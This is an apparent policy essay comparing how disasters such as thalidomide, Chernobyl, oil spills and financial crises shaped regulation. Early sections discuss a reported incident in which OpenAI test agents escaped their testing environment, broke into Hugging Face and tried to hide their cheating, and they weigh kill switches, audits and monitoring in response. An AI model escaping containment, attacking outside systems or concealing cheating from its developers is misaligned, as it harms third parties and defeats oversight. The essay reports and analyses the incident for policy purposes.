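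Polls repeated over several years are more useful. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023, and it was still about 50 percent in 2025. The jump came in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and no single accident explains it. It seems people became more worried because they saw what the technology could do.

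Experiments can isolate a cause better than polls can. For *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to about 10,800 people in three survey experiments. Headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe, but they still worried more about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The headlines described predictions, so the result is weak evidence of how people react to an actual incident or how long the reaction lasts.

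### What each proposal would do about a failed test

The break-in began during OpenAI's testing, and one of the two models involved had not been released. Peter Wallich, who used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation doesn't cover what companies do with their models internally.

When Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act, they said it addressed the problems caused by the break-in, but as written it probably would not have applied to it. The government's emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. Fox News and Tom's Hardware conclude that an identical break-in would probably not trigger the power.

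A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing a shutdown order would surely rely on that phrase.

A sensible reason for the exemption is that AI companies routinely provoke bad behaviour in tests, and they would do so less often if every bad result could lead to a federal order. Congress could keep the exemption for tests that stay contained and end it as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.

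Even without the exemption, a kill switch is useful only if someone knows there is a reason to use it. The attack took place between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. It could presumably have stopped them at any time. Bonta alleges that the company missed or ignored signs before the attack that agents had got out, which would be a failure of monitoring. The bill's duty to report incidents addresses this problem more directly, but the reports would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so other labs and the public might learn little from them.

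Mandatory audits could do more to prevent a repeat if auditors can inspect test environments, logs and staffing to find out whether anyone is watching the agents. Auditors who only test a finished model before release will miss accidents during development. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for AI developers, asked senators for independent evaluation and stronger monitoring throughout development. His company would gain from such a rule, but his advice fits this case well.

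Auditors also need access, and Hawley complained that OpenAI had given outside investigators only a limited view of the break-in. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test of dangerous abilities, so a law that requires more such tests without requiring secure places to run them could lead to more break-ins.

One advantage of liability is that it can apply whether the model was on sale or in a test. Hawley summed up the idea as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the subcommittee that existing negligence and product liability law might already apply, but that criminal law is hard to apply to autonomous systems because it usually requires proof of human intent. He asked lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was not careless. His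 proposal might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, since it is doubtful that a platform for AI models counts as critical infrastructure.

The amounts involved also limit how well liability works. If a court counted one violation for each of the 700 agents, California's penalty would be $1.75 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. An AI disaster, however, could cost more than any company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would not reflect the full danger. Liability probably works best for harms between these extremes.

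California already had a law that came close to covering the break-in. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state and share summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Most of the incidents it lists involve death or injury, but they also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law exempts tests designed to provoke that deception. Since OpenAI was testing for hacking rather than deception, the agents' attempts to hide their cheating might count as a reportable incident. This exemption is narrower than the one in the Kill Switch Act and fits this kind of accident better.

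### The deaths that preceded California's chatbot law

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In January 2025 Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced SB 243, a bill on "companion" chatbots, which can carry on something like a personal relationship with the user, and Garcia campaigned for it. In August 2025, a few weeks before the final votes, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Governor Newsom signed the bill on October 13.

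The law took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and to take a break. They must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for these users. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

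These binding rules followed identifiable deaths, and the link between the harm and the response is much clearer than for anything Congress has considered since the break-in. But the rules address the harm only moderately well. In its answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If that is true, referrals alone are weak protection for someone who keeps talking to the same chatbot for months. Legislators had also dropped a requirement for outside audits from the bill. On the day Newsom signed it, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that might foreseeably encourage self-harm. He thought it could amount to a ban for minors.

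SB 243 had some political advantages that rules on AI agents lack. Parents could tell legislators what had happened to their children, complying cost companies little, and nobody could plausibly argue that reminding teenagers to take breaks would help China win the AI race. Even politicians who want to override state AI laws tend to make an exception for children, as the FRONTIER Act does. When California sued over the break-in, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot.

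Newsom signed SB 243 almost a year after Garcia filed her lawsuit, even though his party also controlled the legislature. By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since the break-in, with an election in between, so it is too early to conclude that Congress will do nothing.

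## When a shock changes the rules and when it does not

The times in the table run from when the public learned of the shock to when a government or international body adopted the first lasting, binding rule in response.

| Case | Kind of shock | Proposal ready beforehand | Institution ready | Clear attribution | Industry's position | Time to first binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide (United States) | Harm, mostly abroad | Yes, a stalled bill on drug prices and efficacy | Yes, the FDA | Yes | Opposed the price measures | 87 days |
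| Chernobyl | Harm | Yes, voluntary guidelines | Yes, the IAEA | Yes for the country, no for the cause | Had little to lose from a warning treaty | 5 months |
| Ozone hole | Discovery | Yes, plans for CFC controls and a 1987 deadline | Yes, the UN Environment Programme | Not until after the treaty | American producers accepted controls, European ones resisted | 28 months |
| September 11 | Deliberate harm | Yes, a little-ratified treaty and powers Congress had refused | Yes, the UN Security Council | Yes | Airlines had resisted paying for security | 17 days |
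| Covid-19 | Harm | For some national rules, but not for a treaty | WHO, with no power to compel | No | Vaccine makers and many researchers were wary of new duties | 8 weeks in China, over 4 years at WHO |
| Hugging Face break-in | Minor harm and a demonstration | Yes, a draft kill switch bill | No regulator with power over testing | Yes | OpenAI and Hugging Face did not ask for rules at first | None by early December 2026 |

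Some of these times depend on where the count starts. Kennedy signed the drug law 87 days after Americans read about thalidomide, but more than ten months after Grünenthal withdrew the drug in West Germany. The two Covid figures are for China's ban on eating wild animals and WHO's amended health regulations.

In every case where a rule followed a shock within six months, somebody had already written much of it or, in China's case, had already tried a narrower ban. But a draft isn't enough, since Lieu and Moran had written their bill before anyone outside heard of the break-in, and Congress had not voted on it by early December. Whether a draft exists is also a weak test of whether a shock will produce a rule, because in most fields somebody has one.

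### Two lists of conditions

Researchers have recently drawn up two lists of the conditions needed for a shock to change the rules, both with AI in mind. One covers only international agreements and has five conditions: an established institution that can bring governments together, clear attribution, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests, and a ready solution.

Chernobyl meets these conditions fairly well, as expected, since the list is based partly on Chernobyl. The ozone hole did not meet two of them. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol before scientists agreed on what caused the hole, and DuPont had expected to need about five years to bring substitutes to market. Chemists had explained how CFCs destroy ozone in 1974, and spray can makers already had other propellants, so a defender of the list could argue that both conditions were met. But if a plausible theory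 and a partial substitute are enough, the conditions rule out very few cases.

September 11 is a problem for the condition on cross-border harm, because the attacks took place in one country and still led to faster and stronger international rules than Covid did. The victims came from dozens of countries and other governments feared they would be next, but Covid did much more harm and did it in many more countries. One difference was that in 2001 the United States could use the UN Security Council, whose fifteen members can bind all other UN members, while no body had that power for pandemics.

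Fukushima is better evidence that cross-border harm matters, because it met most of the other conditions and the Swiss amendment still failed. But the cost to plant owners may explain that failure just as well as the lack of harm abroad.

Political alignment is the hardest condition to test because people usually infer it from the result. In March 1986, the month before the Chernobyl accident, few observers would have said that the Cold War powers were ready to agree on nuclear accidents, but by October it looked obvious that they had been. Alignment could help with prediction only if observers judged it from evidence that predates the shock, such as past votes or who would have to pay.

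Wilkinson and colleagues think the outcome depends on different factors: how people frame the event, whether someone has concentrated and legitimate authority to act, whether pathways for coordination (such as laws, forums or emergency procedures) are already established, and whether the main parties' incentives align well enough for the changes to last. They think policy entrepreneurs play a large part in the last of these. They also think lasting rules are more likely if a shock harms all the major powers equally, so that none can blame another or gain an advantage.

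The cases in the table fit that expectation poorly. Chernobyl hurt the Soviet Union and its neighbours far more than the United States, September 11 hurt mainly the United States, and both led to binding international rules within months. Covid came closest to hurting every major power and had the weakest result. Unequal harm can even help bring about new rules. The United States pushed other governments to act in 2001 because it was the country attacked, and in 1986 the Soviet Union had to make up for its embarrassing silence about Chernobyl.

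Concentrated authority explains how fast rules arrive better than it explains whether they arrive. The drug law of 1962 went through Congress in the ordinary way, and governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol even though each could have refused to sign it. The framing of a shock is harder to use as a condition because people fight over it after the event, so nobody can check beforehand whether it is in place.

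Several of these conditions matter only for treaties. A national legislature can act on harm to its own citizens or even, as with thalidomide, on harm mostly to citizens of other countries. It doesn't need the harm to cross borders or fall equally on rival powers, or a forum that its rivals will attend. It also needs only a majority to pass a law, while a treaty binds only the governments that accept it.

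Attribution matters for both national laws and treaties, but some rules require more of it than others. After Chernobyl, a treaty on early warning required much less attribution than rules on reactor design would have.

### The financial crisis and WannaCry

Apart from Covid, Wilkinson and colleagues base their list mainly on the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017.

Wilkinson and colleagues' main example of success is the 2008 financial crisis. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at about the same time. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and legal powers to respond, and their governments could coordinate through the G20. The governments turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. Regulators agreed on the Basel III standards, which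 include how much capital banks must hold. The US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad overhaul of financial regulation. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that people still dispute how well the response worked, and that poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them.

They also argue that regulators understood the causes clearly, which is more doubtful. Congress set up a commission to find the causes of the crisis, but passed Dodd-Frank in July 2010, six months before the commission reported. Four of the commission's ten members dissented from its report, in two separate statements. The reforms were not especially fast either, since Dodd-Frank came almost two years after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Basel III binds a country's banks only once that country puts it into law.

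WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted over a third of the hospital trusts and similar bodies in England's National Health Service, which had to cancel appointments and operations. The disruption cost £92 million. A researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address that the program checked before running. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw WannaCry exploited two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

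After the WannaCry attack in 2017, Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks. Wilkinson and colleagues say that hardly any international rules followed because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan. They credit the attack with helping governments clarify that hospitals are off limits, but UN experts had already agreed on norms for cyberspace in 2015. Britain's binding security rules for essential services, including hospitals, took effect in May 2018, but they implemented a European directive from 2016. WannaCry is therefore decent evidence that a limited shock can improve how a government handles emergencies, but poor evidence that it leads to new law.

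Wilkinson and colleagues also draw contrasting lessons from the two cases. They expect the most comprehensive rules to follow a shock that hits every major power, as the financial crisis did, but they think, based on WannaCry, that it is easier to coordinate a response to a narrow technical crisis. Both could be true if experts handle a narrow emergency well among themselves and only a huge one makes legislators act.

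### A bill that had been waiting since 1975

People forget the shocks that changed nothing, so famous disasters cannot show how often a shock changes the rules or which conditions make the difference. AI Impacts lists twelve warning signs from the history of technology and reports no clear effect on policy for only two of them, extreme weather and the theory that Covid came from a laboratory. This is partly because it looks for events whose resulting policies lasted for decades. *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, a legal article about the American law, pairs the poisoned neighbourhood of Love Canal, the Bhopal gas leak and the Exxon Valdez oil spill with the laws that followed, and concludes that crisis and legislation form a pattern. But even if every remembered case had a ready proposal and a working institution, the forgotten ones may have had them too.

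Oil spills are a useful case because someone recorded the disasters that did not change the rules. Walter Jones, a North Carolina Democrat who chaired the House committee on merchant shipping, had been trying since 1975 to pass a bill that would have made spillers pay up to a fixed limit and created a fund, financed by the oil industry, to cover the rest. *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989) reviews the disasters that had not been enough to get such a bill passed.

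Earlier spills had led to a law fairly quickly. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled 29 million gallons off Britain and France, and in 1969 an offshore well polluted the beaches of Santa Barbara, California. In 1970 Congress made shipowners liable for cleanup costs, up to $14 million. Other federal and state laws followed, and by 1975 they overlapped and sometimes conflicted. Jones's bill was meant to replace them with a single system.

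In December 1976 the tanker *Argo Merchant* ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts, and spilled about 8.5 million gallons of oil. The House passed the bill nine months later by 322 votes to 59. The Senate did not pass its version until October 1978, ten days before the session ended, which left no time to reconcile the two. By then the *Amoco Cadiz* had spilled 68 million gallons off Brittany. In June 1979 a Mexican well, Ixtoc I, began leaking, and it released up to 140 million gallons over nine months. The House passed the bill again in 1980, by 288 votes to 11.

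Congress then turned its attention to toxic waste after another shock, the leak of chemicals into homes at Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York. Members attached the oil bill to the waste bill, hoping it would pass, but negotiators removed it. The waste law also took the oil bill's nickname, "Superfund". *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990* counts Love Canal as a success for crisis-driven law, but the event also helped delay the oil law by ten years.

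The main dispute was whether a federal law should override state rules on spills, some of which set no limit on liability, and none of the spills settled it. The Reagan administration opposed the bill from 1981 to 1984, then changed its mind. In 1986 Congress approved a tax of 1.3 cents a barrel to finance a compensation fund, but did not approve the rules for paying compensation.

Jones introduced his bill yet again on March 16, 1989, according to NOAA. Eight days later the *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons, much less than the *Amoco Cadiz* or Ixtoc I had.

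Even then, passing the law took almost seventeen months. The Senate passed a bill in August 1989 and the House in November, but negotiators made little progress combining them. In *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, Crow (1990) thought new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might push them to act. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that in late June 1990 the Senate's Democratic leader, George Mitchell, was still fighting a House provision to adopt two international treaties, which he said were meant to override state and federal law.

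Mitchell's side won, and the final law left the states free to set stricter liability. Both houses passed it unanimously, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on August 18, 1990. In *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, Moorman and Stone attribute the unanimous votes to public concern over the *Exxon Valdez* and three further spills within 24 hours of each other. NOAA dates the three spills to the summer of 1989.

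The reporter Anne Mulkern, writing at the time of the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, pointed out that the law took this long even though both parties, the industry and environmental groups all agreed that Congress should pass one. The House had been voting for such a bill since 1977, so it must already have seen the need before the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The spill seems instead to have changed the argument about whether to limit what a state could recover. With oil on Alaska's beaches and a rich American company responsible, few politicians wanted to defend such a limit. The law also required double hulls on tankers, while Jones's bills had been mostly about who paid.

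### Why earthquakes changed more laws than hurricanes

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* partly avoids the problem of forgotten disasters by comparing whole classes of event in the United States, namely hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland measured attention largely through testimony to congressional committees. He examined whether it grew with news coverage, deaths and damage, the number of people affected and the groups that mobilised, and whether it varied with how well or badly people spoke of existing policy.

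In the lecture slides *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, Birkland (2005) reports that these factors explained attention to earthquakes better than attention to hurricanes. Witnesses who discussed a particular earthquake talked mostly about disaster relief, but those who discussed earthquakes in general talked about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage. With hurricanes, witnesses talked about relief in both cases. In other words, people who cared about earthquakes kept working on prevention between disasters.

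California has repeatedly passed safety laws after earthquakes. Within a month of the 1933 Long Beach earthquake, which destroyed schools, the state passed a law on safer school buildings. The 1971 San Fernando earthquake led to laws on hospitals and on building near faults. In 1986 California passed two more earthquake laws in response to the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. Seismologists and structural engineers had professional societies, proposals and allies such as the California senator Alan Cranston, and they got a national earthquake programme in 1977. The equivalent programme for windstorms came in 2004.

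Birkland found only one hurricane with a comparable influence on state policy, Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992. It exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of the building code, and Florida changed both the code and its enforcement. Advocates explain only part of the difference between earthquakes and hurricanes. Large earthquakes kept hitting the same state, while hurricanes were spread along a long coast. Hurricanes are also less frightening because people can see them coming and leave. Engineers can strengthen a building against an earthquake, but protecting people from hurricanes often means telling them not to build by the sea, which is unpopular.

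Unlike natural disasters, oil spills and nuclear accidents have a company to blame and usually a group that already opposed it. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that after an event some groups try to widen the dispute and others try to contain it. Explanations for the *Exxon Valdez* spill included an act of God, a drunken captain and government interference, and each suggested a different remedy. But anyone could see the oil, so environmental groups could more easily argue that the harm was serious. The harm from Three Mile Island was invisible and perhaps negligible, and supporters and opponents of nuclear power could each claim that the accident had proved them right.

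Birkland mainly measures attention in Congress, not the passage of laws. His comparison still suggests a condition that neither list states clearly enough, which is that a finished draft needs people who will keep pushing it several years later, when nobody else is interested. In 1989, only three of the original sixteen House sponsors, including Jones, were still leading the effort.

### How long a window stays open

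In *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that American attention rarely stays on any domestic problem for long, even an important one. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle. At first only specialists care about the problem, though it may already be bad. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Next they realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. Interest falls as some people get discouraged or bored and others find the subject threatening. Finally the problem gets only occasional attention, though it is often still unsolved.

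The cycle suggests that the best time to pass a rule is before people start counting the costs. That fits the Patriot Act, which Bush signed after 45 days, and the nuclear warning treaty, which cost the industry little. The oil bill reached the stage of counting costs when the House and Senate had to agree on who would pay, and new spills helped it pass. In these cases the useful period lasted from a few weeks to about a year and a half. That range is probably too generous as a forecast, because it comes from laws that passed.

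Downs described a tendency and did not measure how long each stage lasts. Some subjects also hold attention much longer than others. Covid dominated the news for two years, though the public had largely lost interest by the time governments were negotiating seriously.

The window for new rules can also close while people still care. Unpassed bills in Congress die at the end of each two-year term, as the oil bill did in 1978, and the AI Kill Switch Act now faces the same kind of deadline. Wilkinson and colleagues add that a new crisis can draw attention away from the old one, as Love Canal did.

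Downs also noted that the institutions legislators set up during the period of enthusiasm can outlast it. The Montreal Protocol's members were already due to meet regularly when scientists established the cause of the ozone hole in 1988, so the members could tighten the treaty without waiting for another shock.

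## Whether rules written after disasters address the risk

A government can act within weeks of a disaster and still leave people exposed to much of the danger. The table rates how well the rules in each case address the immediate cause of the harm and the wider risk behind it.

| Case and rules | Fit to the immediate cause | Fit to the wider risk |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide: the 1962 drug law | Poor: proof that a drug works does not reveal harm to a fetus | Good: companies had to test drugs properly and wait for approval |
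| Chernobyl: the 1986 treaties | Poor: neither covers how a country builds or runs a reactor | Partial: neighbours should get a warning, but unsafe plants can keep running |
| Ozone hole: the Montreal Protocol, as tightened from 1990 | Good: it phased out the chemicals responsible | Good: members can add other chemicals, though feedstocks are exempt |
| September 11: the aviation and surveillance laws | Good: locked cockpit doors make a repeat very hard | Partial: terrorists can choose other targets |
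| Covid-19: China's wildlife ban, the WHO rules and the American research policy | Unclear: nobody has established the origin | Poor: WHO still cannot inspect, and the Pandemic Agreement is not in force |
| Hugging Face break-in: the AI Kill Switch Act, still a bill | Poor: it exempts structured testing | Partial: it would allow a shutdown, but leaves out open-weight models |

The ratings depend on how one describes the hazard. For example, the notification treaty addresses the hazard at Chernobyl fairly well if that hazard was the Soviet government's silence rather than its reactor.

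A good rating on one scale does not reliably predict a good rating on the other, as the drug law and the laws passed after September 11 show. Only the Montreal Protocol, after it was tightened, rates well on both.

Rules written after a disaster often fit that disaster better than the next one. An essay published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2009) argues that in a well-regulated field every catastrophe is new, because investigators have already dealt with the causes of earlier ones. After the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators learned how to prevent another crisis of the same kind. Fixing one cause at a time has worked well in aviation, where each crash kills a limited number of people and lessons accumulate. It works less well for hazards whose worst case is far beyond anything on record. *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* (Bennear,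 2017) gives the example of the levees around New Orleans, which engineers had designed for "standard" hurricanes, not one as severe as Katrina.

### How a rule misses the hazard

Legislators in a hurry use existing bills, which may have had another purpose, as Kefauver's efficacy rule did. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, describes a similar case from finance in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*. After accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required an auditor to vouch for each listed company's internal controls. Congress had copied the provision from a 1991 law on banks, and Romano says that nobody analysed whether it suited companies of every size and type. Congress exempted the smallest companies in 2010.

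Rules drafted before a disaster can still suit it, as the IAEA's guidelines for nuclear accidents did when one occurred. Problems arise when a sponsor presents an old proposal as the answer to a new problem and nobody has time to check whether it fits.

Rules also tend to address the most vivid explanation for a disaster. After TWA Flight 800 exploded, Congress quickly paid for bomb detectors. In December 1996 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, recommended measures against flammable vapour in fuel tanks, the actual cause of the explosion. It was 2008 before the Federal Aviation Administration required airlines to install equipment that reduces the vapour.

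People and companies may also respond to a rule by moving to another hazard. Romano uses "dynamic uncertainty", a term from research on terrorism, for the way a rule changes the behaviour of those it covers and so changes the risk. She blames the Basel accords, the international standards on bank capital, for some of the damage in 2008. The accords let banks hold less capital against home mortgages and government bonds than against other assets, so banks around the world bought a lot of both. When mortgage securities collapsed, the banks all lost money at once. The travellers who drove instead of flying after September 11 also moved to another hazard, although they were not trying to get around any rule.

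Officials also write and keep rules to protect themselves from blame. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American response to the 2008 crisis, required agencies to write 400 rules and carry out 87 studies. By the law's first anniversary, the agencies had missed 104 deadlines. Romano thinks legislators delegate on this scale because they get credit for acting and can blame the agency if the policy fails. She rejects the kinder explanation that they knew too little and left the details to experts, because Congress gave the experts far too little time. Fear of blame can also preserve a rule long after it stops being useful, as the American shoe rule showed.

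### Availability cascades and probability neglect

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily one can think of an example. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this habit can spread alarm through a society. A few people express alarm about a risk. Others, who know little about it, take the alarm as evidence and repeat it. The repetition makes examples easier to recall, so the risk seems more likely to the next person. Some people have doubts but keep quiet because voicing them would look callous or disloyal. Legislators then face a public that appears more certain than many of its members are. Activists, companies or officials sometimes start such a cascade on purpose.

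Kuran and Sunstein's examples include Love Canal, the TWA crash and a scare over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. They accept that cascades can also do good by drawing attention to a neglected danger. Public alarm about the ozone hole ran ahead of the science between 1985 and 1987, and it turned out to be justified. A cascade can therefore help explain why one hazard gets a rule and another doesn't, but somebody has to measure the risk to show that the rule is wrong.

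A few years later, Sunstein introduced the term "probability neglect" for a different error. People in a cascade overestimate how likely a harm is, whereas people showing probability neglect are so upset by the thought of it that its likelihood hardly affects what they want done. Sunstein drew on an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would hypothetically pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical answer was $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. For a loss of $20 instead of a shock, the typical answers were $1 and $18.

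This suggests that voters may demand protection from a frightening event without asking how much a given measure reduces its likelihood. The expensive air marshal programme is a plausible example. *Precautions against What* (Sunstein, 2005) adds that precautions create new hazards, so a government that focuses only on the vivid risk can easily increase another one.

Kuran and Sunstein want to insulate civil servants more from public pressure and create a scientific database on risks that anyone can easily consult. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that expert cost-benefit analysis hides disputes about values. Two people can agree on how many deaths a nuclear plant is likely to cause and still disagree about whether to accept them, because one distrusts large companies and the other dislikes state control. On this view, experts who are left to make the decision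 also settle the dispute about values, without acknowledging it.

That is a good objection to letting experts decide what is worth protecting, but a much weaker one to letting them establish what happened. The failures with TWA 800 and the Chernobyl control rods were failures in establishing what happened.

### Romano and Coffee on crisis laws

Romano makes a broader argument about American financial regulation in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, where she describes a pattern she considers close to invariable. Congress passes major financial laws only in a crisis, when it knows least about what went wrong. It uses ready-made solutions, which often suit the problem badly. Markets then change in ways nobody predicted, and the system of checks and balances makes the law very hard to repeal. Congress took decades to undo the separation of commercial and investment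 banking that it had imposed in 1933.

She proposes that a law passed in a crisis lapse after five or six years unless Congress votes to keep it. The law would include criteria for judging its success, such as whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. A panel of independent experts would then recommend keeping, changing or repealing the law. If the responsible committees ignored the recommendation, the full House and Senate would vote on it.

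John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, accepts that financial reform comes mostly after crashes but draws the opposite lesson. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), he explains that investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised, while the financial industry is compact and rich, so in normal times the industry wins. A crisis makes it worthwhile for a politician to organise the investors, and a law passes. Then attention fades, regulators write timid rules and enforce them half-heartedly, and Congress eventually weakens the law. Coffee calls this cycle the regulatory sine curve. He agrees that crisis laws have flaws, but thinks the industry gets those removed quickly enough without help, and that an expiry date would give the industry a guaranteed opportunity to remove the useful parts as well.

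Romano replies that labour unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers are also well organised and lobby constantly, and that businesses often disagree with one another. She also argues that if Coffee is right about industry's hold on regulators, he should prefer a public vote in Congress to quiet changes inside an agency. This is her best point, but a public vote helps only if the public is still paying attention, which it may not be six years after a crisis.

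Romano (2024) has since reported that crises are associated with financial legislation, and that crisis laws differ significantly from others in how much regulation they produce. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* links the larger effect of crisis laws partly to heavy media coverage of banking before they pass. These findings support the claim that crisis laws are different but do not show that they are worse, because a law can produce a lot of regulation and still fit the risk well.

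The cases outside finance support only part of Romano's argument. Congress knew what had caused the thalidomide injuries by October 1962, so ignorance cannot explain why the drug law was poorly suited to preventing them. Her point about recycled proposals explains it much better. After Chernobyl, governments did not know the cause, but they did not need to know it to agree on a treaty on early warning. Romano's own account of bank capital rules also weakens the link between haste and error. Regulators negotiated the second Basel accord from 1998 to 2004, with plenty of expertise and no immediate crisis, and she thinks they did little better than Congress.

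Coffee's cycle fits finance well. Coffee (2018) wrote that American policy since 2012 had moved almost entirely towards deregulation, and that the rollback had reached what may have been Dodd-Frank's most useful provision, stress testing, in which regulators check whether a bank could survive a severe downturn. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, but the old rules might not have saved it. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, and the Federal Reserve's main stress scenario for 2022 assumed that rates would fall, as they had in 2008. The failure gives some support to both scholars, because industry had weakened the rule and the rule was still partly a response to the previous crisis.

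The cycle often does not appear elsewhere. Drug companies have won faster reviews, but they still have to prove that their drugs work, more than sixty years after that requirement began. The Montreal Protocol grew stricter with time. Airport rules, if anything, lasted too long, perhaps because travellers and taxpayers bore most of the cost. Coffee's account seems most reliable where a rule limits a profitable activity and the people it protects hardly notice the protection.

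### Oil spills, reactors and crashes in *Policy Shock*

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) compares ten cases of offshore oil disasters, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. It finds no standard response. Some governments tightened standards, changed incentives, required more disclosure or reorganised agencies, while others made cosmetic changes that hid inaction.

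The concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, argues that a crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for new rules. It suggests Hurricane Katrina and American mass shootings as possible examples of crises that led to little regulatory change. Congress adopted the American programme against acid rain in 1990 without a crisis. Most of the cases Balleisen and colleagues study are crises that did lead to some change.

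*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists conditions that seem to separate significant change from cosmetic change, including earlier government work on reforms that opponents had blocked, severe harm with identifiable villains and victims, a sense that the same thing could happen here, and repeated crises. Most of these conditions affect how much governments do but have little to do with whether those actions address the risk. Identifiable villains may even lead to rules that fit the risk less well, by drawing attention to a person when the fault lies in a design. Repeated crises are the exception, because they give officials another chance to learn as well as another reason to act.

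Balleisen also found that the process often takes a decade or more. He raised the possibility that the response to the Deepwater Horizon disaster was mostly cosmetic. The drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The government quickly broke up the agency that had collected money from oil companies and regulated their safety. Christopher Carrigan, who wrote the book's chapter on the spill, has argued elsewhere that the agency favoured production largely because Congress and the public wanted more oil. If he is right, breaking up the agency did not remove the pressure to favour production. The government did not issue the main rule on the equipment that had failed to seal the well until 2016, and the next administration loosened it in 2019, much as Coffee would predict.

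### Remedies for poor fit

*Policy Shock* recommends standing agencies that investigate crises and propose reforms. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which left the Department of Transportation in 1974. It cannot make rules, so it has less reason to defend old ones. A standing agency also avoids the need to set up a special commission in the middle of a political fight. Institutional Investor's *A Time for New Regulatory Thinking* recounts that the economist Andrew Lo and others proposed a financial version, which was well received but did not become part of the Dodd-Frank Act.

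Investigators can only recommend changes, which is why the fuel tank fix took twelve years. They also need money and access. In 1990 Congress created a board to investigate chemical accidents, but it did not start work until 1998. Balleisen's requirements include the power to investigate and follow-up on whether anyone acts on the findings. Investigators study the accident that happened, so their work helps rules address the immediate cause more than the wider risk.

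Expiry dates have a mixed record. Romano notes that 35 American states passed laws in the 1970s putting agencies up for periodic renewal. Studies found that the reviews improved how agencies worked and closed some of them, though no major ones. Romano concedes that this research is limited. Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. When it later renewed Section 215, the phone records program run under that section was still secret, so the public could not have an informed debate about it.

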